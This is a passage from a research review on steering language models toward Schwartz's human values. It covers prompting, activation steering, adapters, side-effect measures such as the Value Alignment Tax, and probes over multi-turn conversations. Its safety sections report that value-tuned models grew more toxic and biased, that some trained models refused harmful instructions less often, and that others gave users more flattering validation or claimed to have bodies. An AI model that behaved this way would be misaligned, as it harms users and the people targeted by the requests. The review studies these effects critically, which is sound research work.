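Kim and colleagues found that when a prompt gives one of two similar values more weight, the answers generally reflect that weighting. Opposing values interfere with each other. When the researchers told models to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one typically fell sharply in the answers while the other fell much less or rose slightly.

When a prompt listed five values at different strengths, the one marked "strongly values" dominated the answer. Values marked for rejection were expressed more weakly, but the answer seldom opposed them. If universalism was the dominant value, conformity could fall even when the prompt gave it a positive weight. A long list of priorities therefore doesn't produce an answer that reflects them all in proportion.

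To improve such prompts, PICACO, a method published in 2025, automatically searches for an instruction that makes the answers reflect all the requested values more evenly. It does not change the model's weights.

Whole profiles can still help models predict opinions. Kim and colleagues estimated value profiles for 22 demographic groups in the United States from 5% of the groups' answers to opinion surveys, then had models predict each group's most common answer to other questions. Adding the profile to a prompt that named the group raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4% on religious groups but fell from 60.3% to 57.2% on regional ones. Some of the benefit may arise because the profiles were estimated from the groups' own survey answers.

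### Choosing two values for each question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh built their method for individuals. They had PVQ profiles from 959 people in a nationally representative American sample and selected 152 of them. For each of the nineteen values, they chose eight people who gave it the highest priority, picking profiles that differed from one another as much as possible. The selection covers the whole range of priorities but over-represents unusual people, so the average results may not hold for a typical user.

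When a question comes in, a prompted model rates how relevant each value is to it. The system multiplies this rating by the user's centred score:

$$s_v = u_v \times r_v$$

Here $u_v$ is the user's score for value $v$ and $r_v$ is its relevance, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The two values with the highest products $u_v r_v$ become the targets. If no value is relevant, the system does not steer the model.

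One of their scenarios concerns an offer of a six-month, fully funded residency to produce a series on street vendors. The narrator would have complete freedom there, but also organises medicine deliveries for older neighbours and gives a sister's newborn twins their late bottle. Suppose that Ana, whose centred scores were +0.8 for self-direction and −0.7 for security, asks this question. The other numbers here are invented too:

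| Value | Ana's score ($u$) | Relevance ($r$) | Product ($s$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction in action | +0.8 | 1 | +0.80 |
| Achievement | +0.9 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| Caring | +0.3 | 1 | +0.30 |
| Nature | +1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dependability | −0.2 | 1 | −0.20 |
| Personal security | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.35 |

The targets are self-direction and achievement. Nature is Ana's highest priority, but it has nothing to do with the residency. The prompt also lists up to two relevant values that she ranks below her own average, here dependability and personal security, as values the model should put behind the targets. Caring doesn't appear in the prompt, although it is central to the question and matters to Ana more than average. Poole and Jahanbakhsh stopped at two targets because adding more steering vectors diluted each one and made the text less coherent.

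As written, the formula fails for a user who ranks every relevant value below average. The products for those values are all negative, so irrelevant values, whose products are 0, score highest. A working system would have to choose only among relevant values.

### Eight conditions compared

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B. Three conditions served as baselines: no information about the user, the user's demographics (age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation), and a prompt describing how the user prioritises all nineteen values, from "strongly prioritizes" to "much lower priority". The other conditions applied the two selected values through a prompt, activation steering, LoRA adapters trained by DPO, or a prompt combined with either steering or adapters. The researchers paired each profile with 132 scenarios held out from training, which gave 20,064 answers for each personalised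 condition.

GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, from 1 to 6, with instructions to ignore mere mentions of a value's name. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then compared the order of these ratings with the order of the user's priorities, counting only values relevant to the scenario. Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which for $n$ values without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

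where $d$ is the difference between a value's two ranks. It is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if they are reversed.

Ana's five relevant values, from highest to lowest, are achievement, self-direction, caring, dependability and security. An answer that recommends the residency might express them in the order self-direction, achievement, caring, security, dependability. Four values are one place off, so the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. An answer that tells her to stay at home might have the order caring, dependability, security, self-direction, achievement. The squared differences then add up to 32, and $\rho$ is −0.6.

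The average results are below. A GPT-4o judge scored the quality of the reasoning from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Rank correlation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Activation steering towards two selected values | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Two selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
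| Adapters for two selected values | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Prompt and activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Prompt and adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographics made practically no difference. The fact that a user is a 40-year-old Democrat evidently did very little to help the model predict whether she would take the residency.

Prompting with two selected values worked better than prompting with the full profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh credit both the selection and the contrast between high and low priorities, and the contrast seems to matter a great deal. When they removed the list of lower priorities from the prompt, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295 on a smaller set of answers, which is almost exactly what the full profile achieved. Telling the model which two relevant values to favour, without saying what they should outweigh, apparently has no advantage over giving it the full profile.

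The measure also slightly favours prompts that include only the selected values, because the same kind of relevance rating determines which values go into the prompt and which count towards the score. If the classifier misses a value that a user would consider central, the prompt leaves it out, but the omission doesn't lower the score. The full profile doesn't benefit in this way because it includes all nineteen values.

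Combining the prompt with another method brought a further large gain, possibly because the prompt describes what the user wants while the adapters or vectors weaken the model's usual preferences. But the trained methods also had an advantage in this test, because the test scenarios, though new, had the same format as the training material and involved the same conflicts. For nearly every pair of conflicting values, the researchers used ten scenarios to make the vectors and adapters, one to tune the settings and one for the final test.

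On Qwen3-8B, the prompt with two selected values scored 0.541 alone and 0.543 with activation steering, but adding steering lowered the judge's reasoning score from 3.49 to 2.74. The researchers had tuned activation steering less carefully for Qwen. Adapters scored 0.593 with the prompt and 0.249 without it. If a model follows written instructions well, the more laborious methods may add little to a prompt.

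Prompting worked less well on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model on which the researchers could test only prompts. The correlation was 0.354 with two selected values, 0.214 with the full profile and 0.064 with no information about the user. The conditions ranked in the same order as on Llama.

Even in the best condition, the most prominent value in the answer often didn't match the user's most important relevant value. The overlap between the two averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for the unsteered model.

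### Which users are hardest to match

Correlations were lower for people who put self-enhancement first. This table gives some examples from Llama, for users grouped by their highest value:

| User's highest value | Nothing about the user | Prompt and adapters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | −0.04 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Resources | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Stimulation | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
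| Caring | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Nature | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conjecture that the model's earlier training causes this by making it cautious and considerate by default, so that it easily expresses values that agree with those habits but has more difficulty with values that conflict with them, such as power. The results of Kim and colleagues fit this account, because the less steerable models especially resisted instructions to reject benevolence and universalism.

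However, people who put dominance or resources first gained more from steering than people who put caring or nature first. They still ended up with worse matches because the unsteered model was so far from their priorities. Of the three self-enhancement values in the table, only achievement had both a low result and a small gain. The experiment therefore gives much better evidence that self-enhancement values are hard to match than that the model is hard to move towards them.

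The judge may also contribute to the gap. The scenarios had to offer two equally defensible sides, so power usually appears in a respectable form, such as using money or influence for a good project. The judge could easily miss it or mistake it for achievement.

In other studies, conformity was hard to shift. It barely moved in the test by Kim and colleagues and improved least for Abbo and Belpaeme. Training on survey ratings also failed to shift it reliably until the researchers reworded the statements. Yet users who put conformity to rules first were among the better matched on Llama, at 0.57 with the prompt and adapters. That figure reflects the order of all the relevant values, so the model could achieve it by supporting the neighbouring values of security and tradition without expressing conformity strongly.

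Abbo and Belpaeme had little difficulty with power, and their score for it rose from 0.64 to 0.87. Their model was "uncensored", meaning it was trained without the usual moral guardrails, so the result is consistent with the conjecture that those guardrails make power harder to express. A proper test would compare versions of one model with and without guardrails, using the same questions and judge.

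### The cost in reasoning

As the match with the user improved, the judge's scores for reasoning fell from 4.00 for the unsteered model to 3.41 with the prompt and adapters and 3.16 with the prompt and activation steering. On the judge's scale, 3 means adequate and 4 means strong.

Some of the decline is visible in the answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh print an answer to the residency question produced with both the prompt and activation steering. It recommends going but warns that going could slow the narrator's growth "if you limit yourself to local stories", even though local stories are what the narrator would do by staying at home. The answer produced with the prompt and adapters also recommends going and is much clearer.

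The judge also seems biased against certain values. With the two-value prompt alone, answers steered towards personally focused values, such as achievement and power, scored 3.68 on average, while those steered towards socially focused ones scored 3.86. Because the prompt changes which values the model favours and shouldn't make it reason worse, Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge penalises the values themselves, although they had told it not to. Alternatively, the model may argue less well for positions it seldom takes.

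To check the judge, they had 52 people rate the reasoning in 299 answers with the same instructions:

| What the model received | People's average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 4.10 | 3.97 |
| Two selected values in the prompt | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| Prompt and adapters | 3.88 | 3.41 |

Human ratings also declined, but by only 0.22 points from highest to lowest, compared with 0.56 for the judge's. The decline caused by the adapters is therefore probably smaller than the automatic scores suggest. Activation steering combined with the prompt had the lowest scores of all, but there are no human ratings to check them against.

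Individual ratings were very noisy. Kappa was only 0.10 between two people rating the same answer and 0.21 between a person and the judge. Both figures are low and justify trust only in averages over many answers, though Poole and Jahanbakhsh take the higher one as support for the judge.

### What people noticed in the answers

A second group of 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed particular values, using the judge's scale of 1 to 6. Each person saw five unsteered answers and five produced with the two-value prompt, and rated each answer on three relevant and three irrelevant values.

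| Values rated | Unsteered | Two-value prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Target values | 4.44 | 4.62 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 |

Target values rose by 0.19 points (the averages in the table are rounded), and the others did not change. This is encouraging because readers noticed a change only in the intended values. But the change is small, less than 4% of the scale's range, and the statistical evidence for it is only moderate (p = 0.031).

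The same prompt nearly tripled the rank correlation, from 0.131 to 0.372. Ranks depend only on order, so if an answer expresses several values about equally, a slight change in emphasis can reorder them. The correlation therefore makes the effect look larger than a reader would find it. A reader would notice if one answer to the residency question said "go" and another said "stay", but many pairs of answers must have differed much less than that.

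People's ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.48, which is moderate agreement. This figure may overstate how well the judge can do what the main experiment requires, which is to put the relevant values in the right order. Half the ratings concern irrelevant values, and a judge can agree with people on those just by recognising that, for example, an answer about newborn twins has little to do with conserving nature. A correlation computed only on the relevant values would be more informative.

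Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose the two-value prompt for this check because it does not change the model's style, so readers would respond to the values and not to other changes in the writing. They expect people to agree with the judge at least as well on the stronger methods, but this is an assumption. GPT-4o wrote the full-length answers used to train the adapters, and GPT-4o-mini rated the results, so the adapters could have learned phrases that OpenAI's models associate with a value but that people would overlook. Nobody has compared the judge's value ratings with people's for the condition with the highest correlation, 0.522.

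### Invented dilemmas and real users

The test scenarios favour value steering, because both sides are always defensible and the standard prompt for every condition requires the model to choose one. In an ordinary request for advice, the better option may depend mostly on facts, such as whether the neighbours could get their medicine delivered. A model told to honour Ana's love of independence might not ask about delivery, even though that would be the most useful question.

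Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system also works as if everyone saw the same values in a situation, although annotators such as Alice and Bob found different ones in the same argument. Ana's profile records how much she cares about each value, but not which values she sees in her own problem. The researchers suggest personalising the relevance ratings as well.

The experiment also does not test whether people want advice that follows their priorities. Participants in both human studies filled in the PVQ, but they rated reasoning or the presence of values, not whether an answer suited them. This was deliberate, because how much people like an answer also depends on its style and fluency. Someone who puts achievement first might already know the case for the residency and prefer to hear the case for staying.

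A study could test whether a higher rank correlation is useful to people by having them submit their own dilemmas and choose between two answers, one steered with their own profile and one with a stranger's. Both answers would come from the same method, so they should be similar in style and fluency. If people chose the answer steered with their own profile no more than half the time, a higher correlation would be of little use to them.

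## Effects on other values and on safety

A steered model can reach its target and still have changed in unintended ways. Abootorabi and colleagues' 20 by 20 transfer test measured the average change in each value, but averages can hide changes that cancel out across situations. A model with the intended values may also have become more abusive or more willing to help with a crime.

### The Value Alignment Tax

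Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measure how closely a model's values move together when a developer steers it. They call this co-movement a tax, even when it does no harm, because it makes steering less precise.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 264 everyday scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics. For each scene it wrote 112 actions, one expressing and one suppressing each of the 56 narrow values that make up Schwartz's ten, for a total of 29,568 actions. In one scene, a stay-at-home father makes pancakes while his wife gets ready for work. Savouring the maple syrup expresses pleasure, while going without coffee and concentrating on the children suppresses it.

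The model under test judges each action on a five-point scale. Chen and Shen convert the answers to scores from −1 to +1, reverse the sign for actions that suppress a value, and average the scores of the narrow values within each of Schwartz's ten broad values. A value's shift in a scene is its score after steering minus its score before.

For each pair of values $u$ and $w$, $R_{uw}$ is Spearman's rank correlation between their shifts across the scenes. The tax for one value combines its correlations with all the others, and the tax for the whole system (nVAT) combines the taxes of all $|V|$ values:

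$$\mathrm{VAT}(u) = \sqrt{\sum_{w \neq u} R_{uw}^2} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{nVAT} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_u \mathrm{VAT}(u)^2}$$

(The published formula also includes each value's correlation with itself, which is always 1. The system score could then never be below 1, yet the published scores are around 0.1, so Chen and Shen must have left these terms out.)

Suppose a developer steers a model towards security and records these shifts for three values in four scenes:

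| Value | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security (target) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Conformity | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Stimulation | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.6 between security and conformity, −0.8 between security and stimulation, and 0 between conformity and stimulation. The tax for security is therefore $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.8^2} = 1$. For conformity it is 0.6 and for stimulation 0.8, so nVAT is $\sqrt{(1 + 0.36 + 0.64)/3} \approx 0.82$.

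Stimulation does not change on average, so comparing averages would not show that it falls most in the scene where security rises most. But the tax does not show whether a value rises or falls on average. If every conformity shift were 0.5 lower, conformity would fall by 0.25 on average instead of rising by 0.25, and the tax would still be 0.82 because the order of the shifts would be the same. Chen and Shen measure this separately by dividing a value's average shift by the size of the target's gain. In this example, that measure would change from +1 to −1 for conformity.

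### Three ways of steering compared

Chen and Shen tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the small open model Qwen3-4B. They tried to strengthen security and to weaken power, hedonism and stimulation, with prompts that defined the target value and gave two, four or eight example decisions. They also trained Qwen by supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) and by DPO, both with LoRA. The table gives Qwen's results, with the gain on the target value first and nVAT second. A positive gain means the target value moved in the intended direction.

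| Aim | Prompt with eight examples | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen security | 0.16 / 0.11 | −0.12 / 0.10 | −0.15 / 0.12 |
| Weaken power | 0.09 / 0.10 | −0.01 / 0.12 | 0.09 / 0.14 |
| Weaken hedonism | 0.45 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.09 / 0.12 |
| Weaken stimulation | 0.56 / 0.12 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.08 / 0.11 |

The training figures are averages over several saved stages, except for fine-tuning against hedonism, which had only one usable stage. Prompting did at least as well as training on every aim, and both kinds of training moved security in the wrong direction. Chen and Shen conclude that fine-tuning achieves its gains at a lower tax than DPO, but its average tax was clearly lower only for security and power, where it achieved no gain.

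The tax is also a poor indicator of how far the target moved. With eight examples, Gemini gained 0.83 on hedonism and GPT-4o-mini gained 0.06, but both had a tax of 0.13. In all the main prompting tests, the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15.

Scores this low could be mostly noise. By the formula above, a tax of 0.12 means a typical correlation of 0.04. If Chen and Shen divided by the number of values instead of its square root, which would fit the scores they plot for individual values, the typical correlation is about 0.13. But the test set has only about 80 scenes, so even unrelated values would typically show correlations of about 0.11, positive or negative. Shuffling the scenes separately for each value would show what tax to expect by chance. Chen and Shen resampled the scenes and tried another correlation formula, but neither check can show this.

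### Do the shifts follow Schwartz's circle?

Chen and Shen say that the tax follows the arrangement of values on Schwartz's circle, because the values with the highest tax lie next to each other. Their main examples are conformity, tradition and security. Three values drawn at random from ten would be neighbours one time in twelve, so this is mild evidence at best.

A value's tax also has no sign and doesn't identify which other values it moves with. Tradition would have the same high tax whether it rose with conformity, as Schwartz predicts, or with stimulation, which he doesn't predict. Chen and Shen report that the strongest links often join distant parts of the circle. This would fit the theory well if those links were all negative, but they report links of both signs and don't relate the sign to the distance. Comparing all 45 correlations with distance on the circle would be a proper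 test. Until someone does this, the transfer test by Abootorabi and colleagues is better evidence.

One of the printed examples shows how changing one value can affect another. At a free health fair, the unsteered model offers to guide families to the right services and watch their children. After a prompt to suppress power, it does not offer help and waits quietly while the families manage on their own.

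### Toxicity and bias in value-tuned models

In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (2025), Choi, Lee and colleagues looked for more serious side effects. They used the Value Injection Method and the 2023 argument corpus to tune a separate copy of Llama-2 7B to each of 154 value profiles. Fourteen of the profiles are extreme, with either one value or one higher-order group rated 6 and everything else rated 1. The other 140 are profiles of real European Social Survey respondents, the ten most similar to each extreme profile.

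The researchers compared these models with untuned Llama-2, Llama-2 given a profile in its prompt, and four models tuned on other material. Two of the four were trained to follow instructions (on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets), one to correct grammar and one to summarise chats.

On RealToxicityPrompts, the models completed 3,000 toxic openings ten times each, and a classifier scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average score of each opening's worst completion, then the share of openings with at least one completion scoring 0.5 or more. On HolisticBiasR, the models completed 17,700 openings about people from various groups. The table shows the share of completions that were negative about the group, then the share of minority groups that fared worse than average.

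| Model | Worst toxicity | Openings with a toxic completion | Negative completions | Groups worse than average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.35 | 17.0% | 7.6% | 94.4% |
| Alpaca | 0.19 | 4.9% | 15.9% | 95.0% |
| Dolly | 0.21 | 5.9% | 15.5% | 93.8% |
| Grammar | 0.20 | 5.2% | 11.7% | 93.0% |
| Chat summaries | 0.36 | 17.6% | 22.4% | 94.3% |
| Profile in the prompt | 0.35 | 17.7% | 16.3% | 96.8% |
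| Tuned to a profile (average of 154) | 0.41 | 30.9% | 18.5% | 95.7% |

Value-tuned models were the most toxic by a clear margin, but the model tuned on chat summaries was more negative about groups. Scores in the table's last column hardly vary.

The comparison with the other tuned models may be a little unfair, because longer completions have more chances to contain abuse. In a printed example, all four of those models finish the opening with a few harmless words, while a value-tuned model continues for several lines and starts swearing. Untuned Llama-2 is the better comparison because it also writes at length, and the difference between it and the value-tuned models is still large.

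### Which values went with which harms

Choi and colleagues then gave the 154 models harmful instructions from two collections, HEx-PHI (330 instructions of 11 kinds) and BeaverTails-Evaluation (700 of 14 kinds). GPT-4o judged the answers. A regression estimated how the share of harmful answers changed with each value's rating. These are the links the researchers discuss, with the reasons they suggest:

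| Value | More harm | Less harm | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | | Hate speech; sexual content | Success by society's standards requires a good reputation |
| Hedonism | Sexual content; child abuse; physical harm; political campaigning | | Pleasure-seeking accompanies delinquency and risk-taking |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity | Thrill-seekers may attack others; a training debate on police entrapment is strict about offenders |
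| Self-direction | Sexual content | | Self-directed people seek more sexual satisfaction |
| Power | Hate speech; discrimination | Abuse; deception; violence; terrorism; privacy violations | Insults assert dominance; training arguments about power often call for preventing violence |
| Security | | Tailored financial advice | Caution about risk |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | | Hostility to outsiders |
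| Universalism | Deception; political campaigning | | Activism for equality; deception perhaps for the common good |

Some links match research on people. Goossen, Johansson Sevä and Larsson (2016), in *Basic human values and white-collar crime*, found that people who value security commit less fraud and tax evasion. This is relevant to the instructions about financial advice because many of them concern illegal schemes.

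Other links differ between people and models. Seddig and Davidov (2018) report in *Values, Attitudes toward Interpersonal Violence, and Interpersonal Violent Behavior* that people who value power are more inclined to violence, but in the models power was associated with less physical violence. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the content of the training arguments. They also cite evidence that activism is common among people who value universalism and uncommon among those who value conformity. They then give reasons why both values should make models campaign more, so their explanations could fit almost any result.

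With ten values and 25 kinds of harm, there are 250 possible links. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about a dozen would appear by chance, so several of the 20 links in the table may not be real.

### An instruction to disregard a value

Choi and colleagues tried two short prompts for the three strongest positive links on HEx-PHI. In the value prompt, they told the model that it might hold the value in question but should disregard it in this context. In the safety prompt, they told it to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. They used the 11 models tuned most closely to each value, and GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the responses from 1 (refuses) to 5 (complies fully).

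| Request (value to disregard) | Model | No prompt | Safety prompt | Value prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content (self-direction) | Untuned | 4.31 | 3.95 | 3.96 | 3.81 |
| | Value-tuned | 4.10 | 2.87 | 2.45 | 2.43 |
| Deception (universalism) | Untuned | 3.51 | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.09 |
| | Value-tuned | 3.43 | 2.91 | 2.69 | 2.54 |
| Political campaigning (universalism) | Untuned | 3.94 | 3.51 | 3.55 | 3.33 |
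| | Value-tuned | 3.50 | 2.87 | 2.65 | 2.30 |

The value prompt reduced the value-tuned models' harm scores by 0.74 to 1.65 points, more than the safety prompt did. But a score of 2.45 is still far from a refusal, and 13% of those answers complied fully.

The results in the "no prompt" column are a problem for the paper's main claim. Value-tuned models averaged slightly less harm than the untuned model on all three kinds of request, even though these requests have the strongest links to the values in question. Value tuning clearly made completions more toxic, but on average it did not make the model more compliant with these requests.

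The value prompt also lowered harm by between 0.07 and 0.52 points in newer models without value tuning (Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen-2.5 7B). On Qwen, however, combining it with the safety prompt worked less well than the safety prompt alone for all three kinds of request. A developer would also need to recognise a dangerous request before knowing which value to suppress, and could refuse the request at that point.

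### Creativity, empathy and other chatbot traits

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, avoid Schwartz's values, which they consider hard to express in a chatbot's replies. They use 15 traits visible in a reply: empathy, creativity, honesty, curiosity, fairness, personalization, legality, engagement, privacy, open-mindedness, humour, justice, discretion, deception and violence. A few overlap with Schwartz's list (justice, for example, is part of universalism), but one can't tell from the results whether changes follow his circular arrangement of values.

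The researchers took pairs of answers from four existing preference datasets and had a Mistral model list the traits in each answer. For each trait, they kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed it and used DPO to train models to prefer that answer, even if people had originally rejected it. They trained eight models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. In the main tests, they also instructed the models to express the trait.

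Related traits often rose together. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained for justice expressed fairness. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

Arora and colleagues tested safety with AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions. Models trained for empathy, honesty, legality and privacy refused more often than before, and those trained for violence and deception refused less often. Training for creativity, which the researchers class as neutral, lowered refusals the most.

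On a benchmark of human-like language, models trained for any of the 15 traits showed more empathy and gave users more validation. Those trained for humour also claimed to have physical bodies. Arora and colleagues worry about this because studies have linked flattering chatbots to overconfidence and dependence in users. They warn that even positive or neutral values can reduce safety or make a model seem more human. On average, the positive traits contributed to the human-like language, while creativity and the two negative traits caused the fall in refusals.

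### Three possible causes

Choi and colleagues believe that the harm arises because a tuned model acts on its values. Alternatively, fine-tuning of any kind might weaken a model's safety training, or the training text might be harmful. The controls in the two studies suggest that the harms don't all have the same cause.

Fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the toxicity, since three of the four models that Choi and colleagues tuned on other data became much less toxic and one stayed about the same. Untuned Llama-2 also seems to have had little safety training to lose, since it complied fully with 65% of the requests for adult content. Negative statements about groups, by contrast, rose after every kind of tuning. The extra validation in the models of Arora and colleagues also looks like a general effect of tuning, since valuing violence can hardly be what made a model trained for violence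 more supportive.

Choi and colleagues ran the argument corpus through a toxicity classifier. Only five of more than 8,000 samples scored above 50%, so the models didn't learn to swear by copying the training text. But polite text can still teach a harmful opinion, and Choi and colleagues themselves trace two of their links to particular training debates. The Value Injection Method makes this hard to rule out because changing the value profile also changes which arguments the model learns to endorse.

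Arora and colleagues' reversed preferences raise a similar worry. Two of their datasets concern safety, where people may have rejected an answer because it was dangerous, and reversing such a pair would train the model to prefer that answer. The number of reversals alone can't explain why training for creativity lowered refusals, because reversals made up 49% of the pairs for creativity and 53% for empathy, and training for empathy increased refusals. The content of the reversed answers could still matter, and retraining for creativity without the reversed pairs would be a simple way to check. The instruction to be creative might also have lowered refusals without any training.

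The best evidence that models act on their values is the comparison among the 154 models. All were trained on the same corpus by the same method, so differences between them must come from their profiles or from the arguments that each profile selected. Putting the profile in the prompt rules out the second explanation, because it involves no training text. This more than doubled Llama-2's negative statements about groups but left toxicity almost unchanged. In a later test with Gemma-3 27B, a profile in the prompt raised negative statements from 16.8% to 23.8%, while tuning raised them only to 18.0%. A profile can therefore bring out prejudice without training text, although the prompt's request for role-play may have contributed.

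The success of the value prompt is weaker evidence because Choi and colleagues didn't try a prompt that named an unrelated value. Telling a model to disregard tradition when someone requests adult content might work just as well, since any such instruction is a hint that the request is suspicious.

The rise in toxicity still has no good explanation. It appeared only after value tuning, and a prompt with the same kind of profile did not produce it. Perhaps training a model to take sides in arguments makes its output more combative, whatever values it is trained on. Researchers could test this by tuning a model on the same arguments with every value rated equally, much like the control model of Nie and colleagues.

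### Telling predicted change from damage

Schwartz's theory predicts some change in values other than the target, and users may want that change. For example, a user who asks for advice that gives more weight to universalism presumably accepts that it will give less weight to power.

Current measures of side effects don't allow for this. Chen and Shen's tax counts all co-movement. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) defines "value leakage" as any increase in a value other than the target. If steering towards universalism also strengthened its neighbour, benevolence, that would count as leakage, but a fall in benevolence would not, even though it would be much more surprising.

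A better approach is to write down the expected changes before steering. Steering towards security, for example, should raise conformity and tradition more than self-direction and stimulation. Centred scores are the safer measure here, but centring lowers the other values when one rises. If security rises by 1 point and the other nine values stay the same, the average rises by 0.1, so each of the nine falls by 0.1 after centring. A small, equal drop in the other values is therefore just a result of centring, but a drop that grows with distance from security would be evidence for the circle.

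A decline in fluency, knowledge or reasoning quality is damage whatever the target value. Reasoning quality fell in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's personalised answers. Changes in safety are harder to judge, because values predict some harmful behaviour in people. A model that puts power first and demeans others may accurately imitate some people who put power first, but that accuracy doesn't make its behaviour acceptable. Developers therefore need limits on harmful answers that apply to every value profile.

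Steering a model both towards and away from a value can help identify the cause. If strengthening power makes a model more abusive and weakening it makes the model less abusive, the abuse probably comes from the value. If both make it more abusive, the training is the more likely cause. The toxicity that Choi and colleagues found looks more like the second case, because their average covers profiles from all around Schwartz's circle, including many with opposite priorities.

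## Whether steering lasts in conversation and reaches decisions

Most of the experiments so far judged a steered model by a single answer. But someone deciding whether to leave a job writes back with objections and may care about a different value from the one the developer chose. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested steering in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who pushed the model either in the same direction as the steering or against it.

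### Ten turns with a user who takes sides

The ten scenarios set opposite values on Schwartz's circle against each other. Five concern self-direction and security, for example, whether to give up a stable job for freer but less predictable work. The other five concern universalism and power, for example, whether a team should share information that gives it an advantage over other teams.

The assistants were Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), which date from 2024 and 2025. Gemma 4 played the user. Within a scenario, the user's opening message was always the same. From the second message on, the user took no side or pushed for one of the two values. Liscio and colleagues compared four steering methods:

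- A system prompt tells the assistant to favour the target value.
- An adaptive prompt adds a reminder whenever another model judges that the last answer leaned towards the opposite value. A stronger lean brings a firmer reminder.
- CAA adds a steering vector, here made by contrasting texts labelled with the two opposite values.
- Soft CAA uses the same vector but weakens it when the activations already point towards the target.

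Soft CAA replaces the strength $\alpha$ with

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{p}}$$

where $p$ measures how far the current activation already points along the vector. With $\alpha = 4$, the strength is 3.5 if $p$ is −2, 2 if $p$ is 0, and 0.5 if $p$ is 2. It never reaches 4, so soft CAA is always a weaker intervention than CAA with the same $\alpha$.

This design gave 570 combinations of model, scenario, method and direction, and the researchers ran each one five times. They never combined steering with a neutral user, so the experiment doesn't show how long steering lasts without pressure from the user.

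### Reading values from activations

To follow the conversations, Liscio and colleagues trained a linear probe for each model. A linear probe is a simple formula that reads information from a model's activations, here

$$s = Wh + b$$

where $h$ is the activation for the last token at one layer, $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $s$ contains ten scores, one for each of Schwartz's original values.

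The training data combined the ValueNet scenarios, 9,244 arguments from the 2023 argument corpus (ValueEval) and 36,783 entries from a version of FULCRA much larger than the one in the 2023 preprint. The researchers converted all the labels to a scale from 0 to 1. If a text had no label for a value, as with nine of the ten values in each ValueNet entry, they left that value out of training for that text.

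The probes had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. AUROC is the probability that a text with a given label scores higher than a text without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Of the four values in the scenarios, the probes detected power least accurately. On texts with graded labels, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the labels was 0.24 to 0.30 for power, compared with about 0.75 for security.

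After each answer, the researchers ran the whole conversation through the model again without steering and applied the probe. They standardised each value's score using its mean and spread in the training data, then subtracted one value from the other:

$$A_t = z_t^{a} - z_t^{b}$$

Here $t$ is the turn, $a$ is the value that the models favour without steering (self-direction or universalism), and $b$ is its opposite (security or power). Two measures summarise a conversation of $T$ turns. The average effect, which Liscio and colleagues call the Temporal Effect, is the mean of $A_t$ over all turns. The net drift is the change from the first turn to the last:

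$$\text{average effect} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \qquad\qquad \text{net drift} = A_T - A_1$$

In one condition, a system prompt steered Qwen towards self-direction while the user pushed for security. $A_t$ averaged 2.10 after the first answer, so a test that stopped there would have found a strong effect. By the second answer, $A_t$ had fallen to between 0.1 and 0.4, and it stayed in that range. The net drift was −1.96. If the nine later answers averaged 0.25, the average across all ten would be about 0.44, and almost half of that would come from the first answer.

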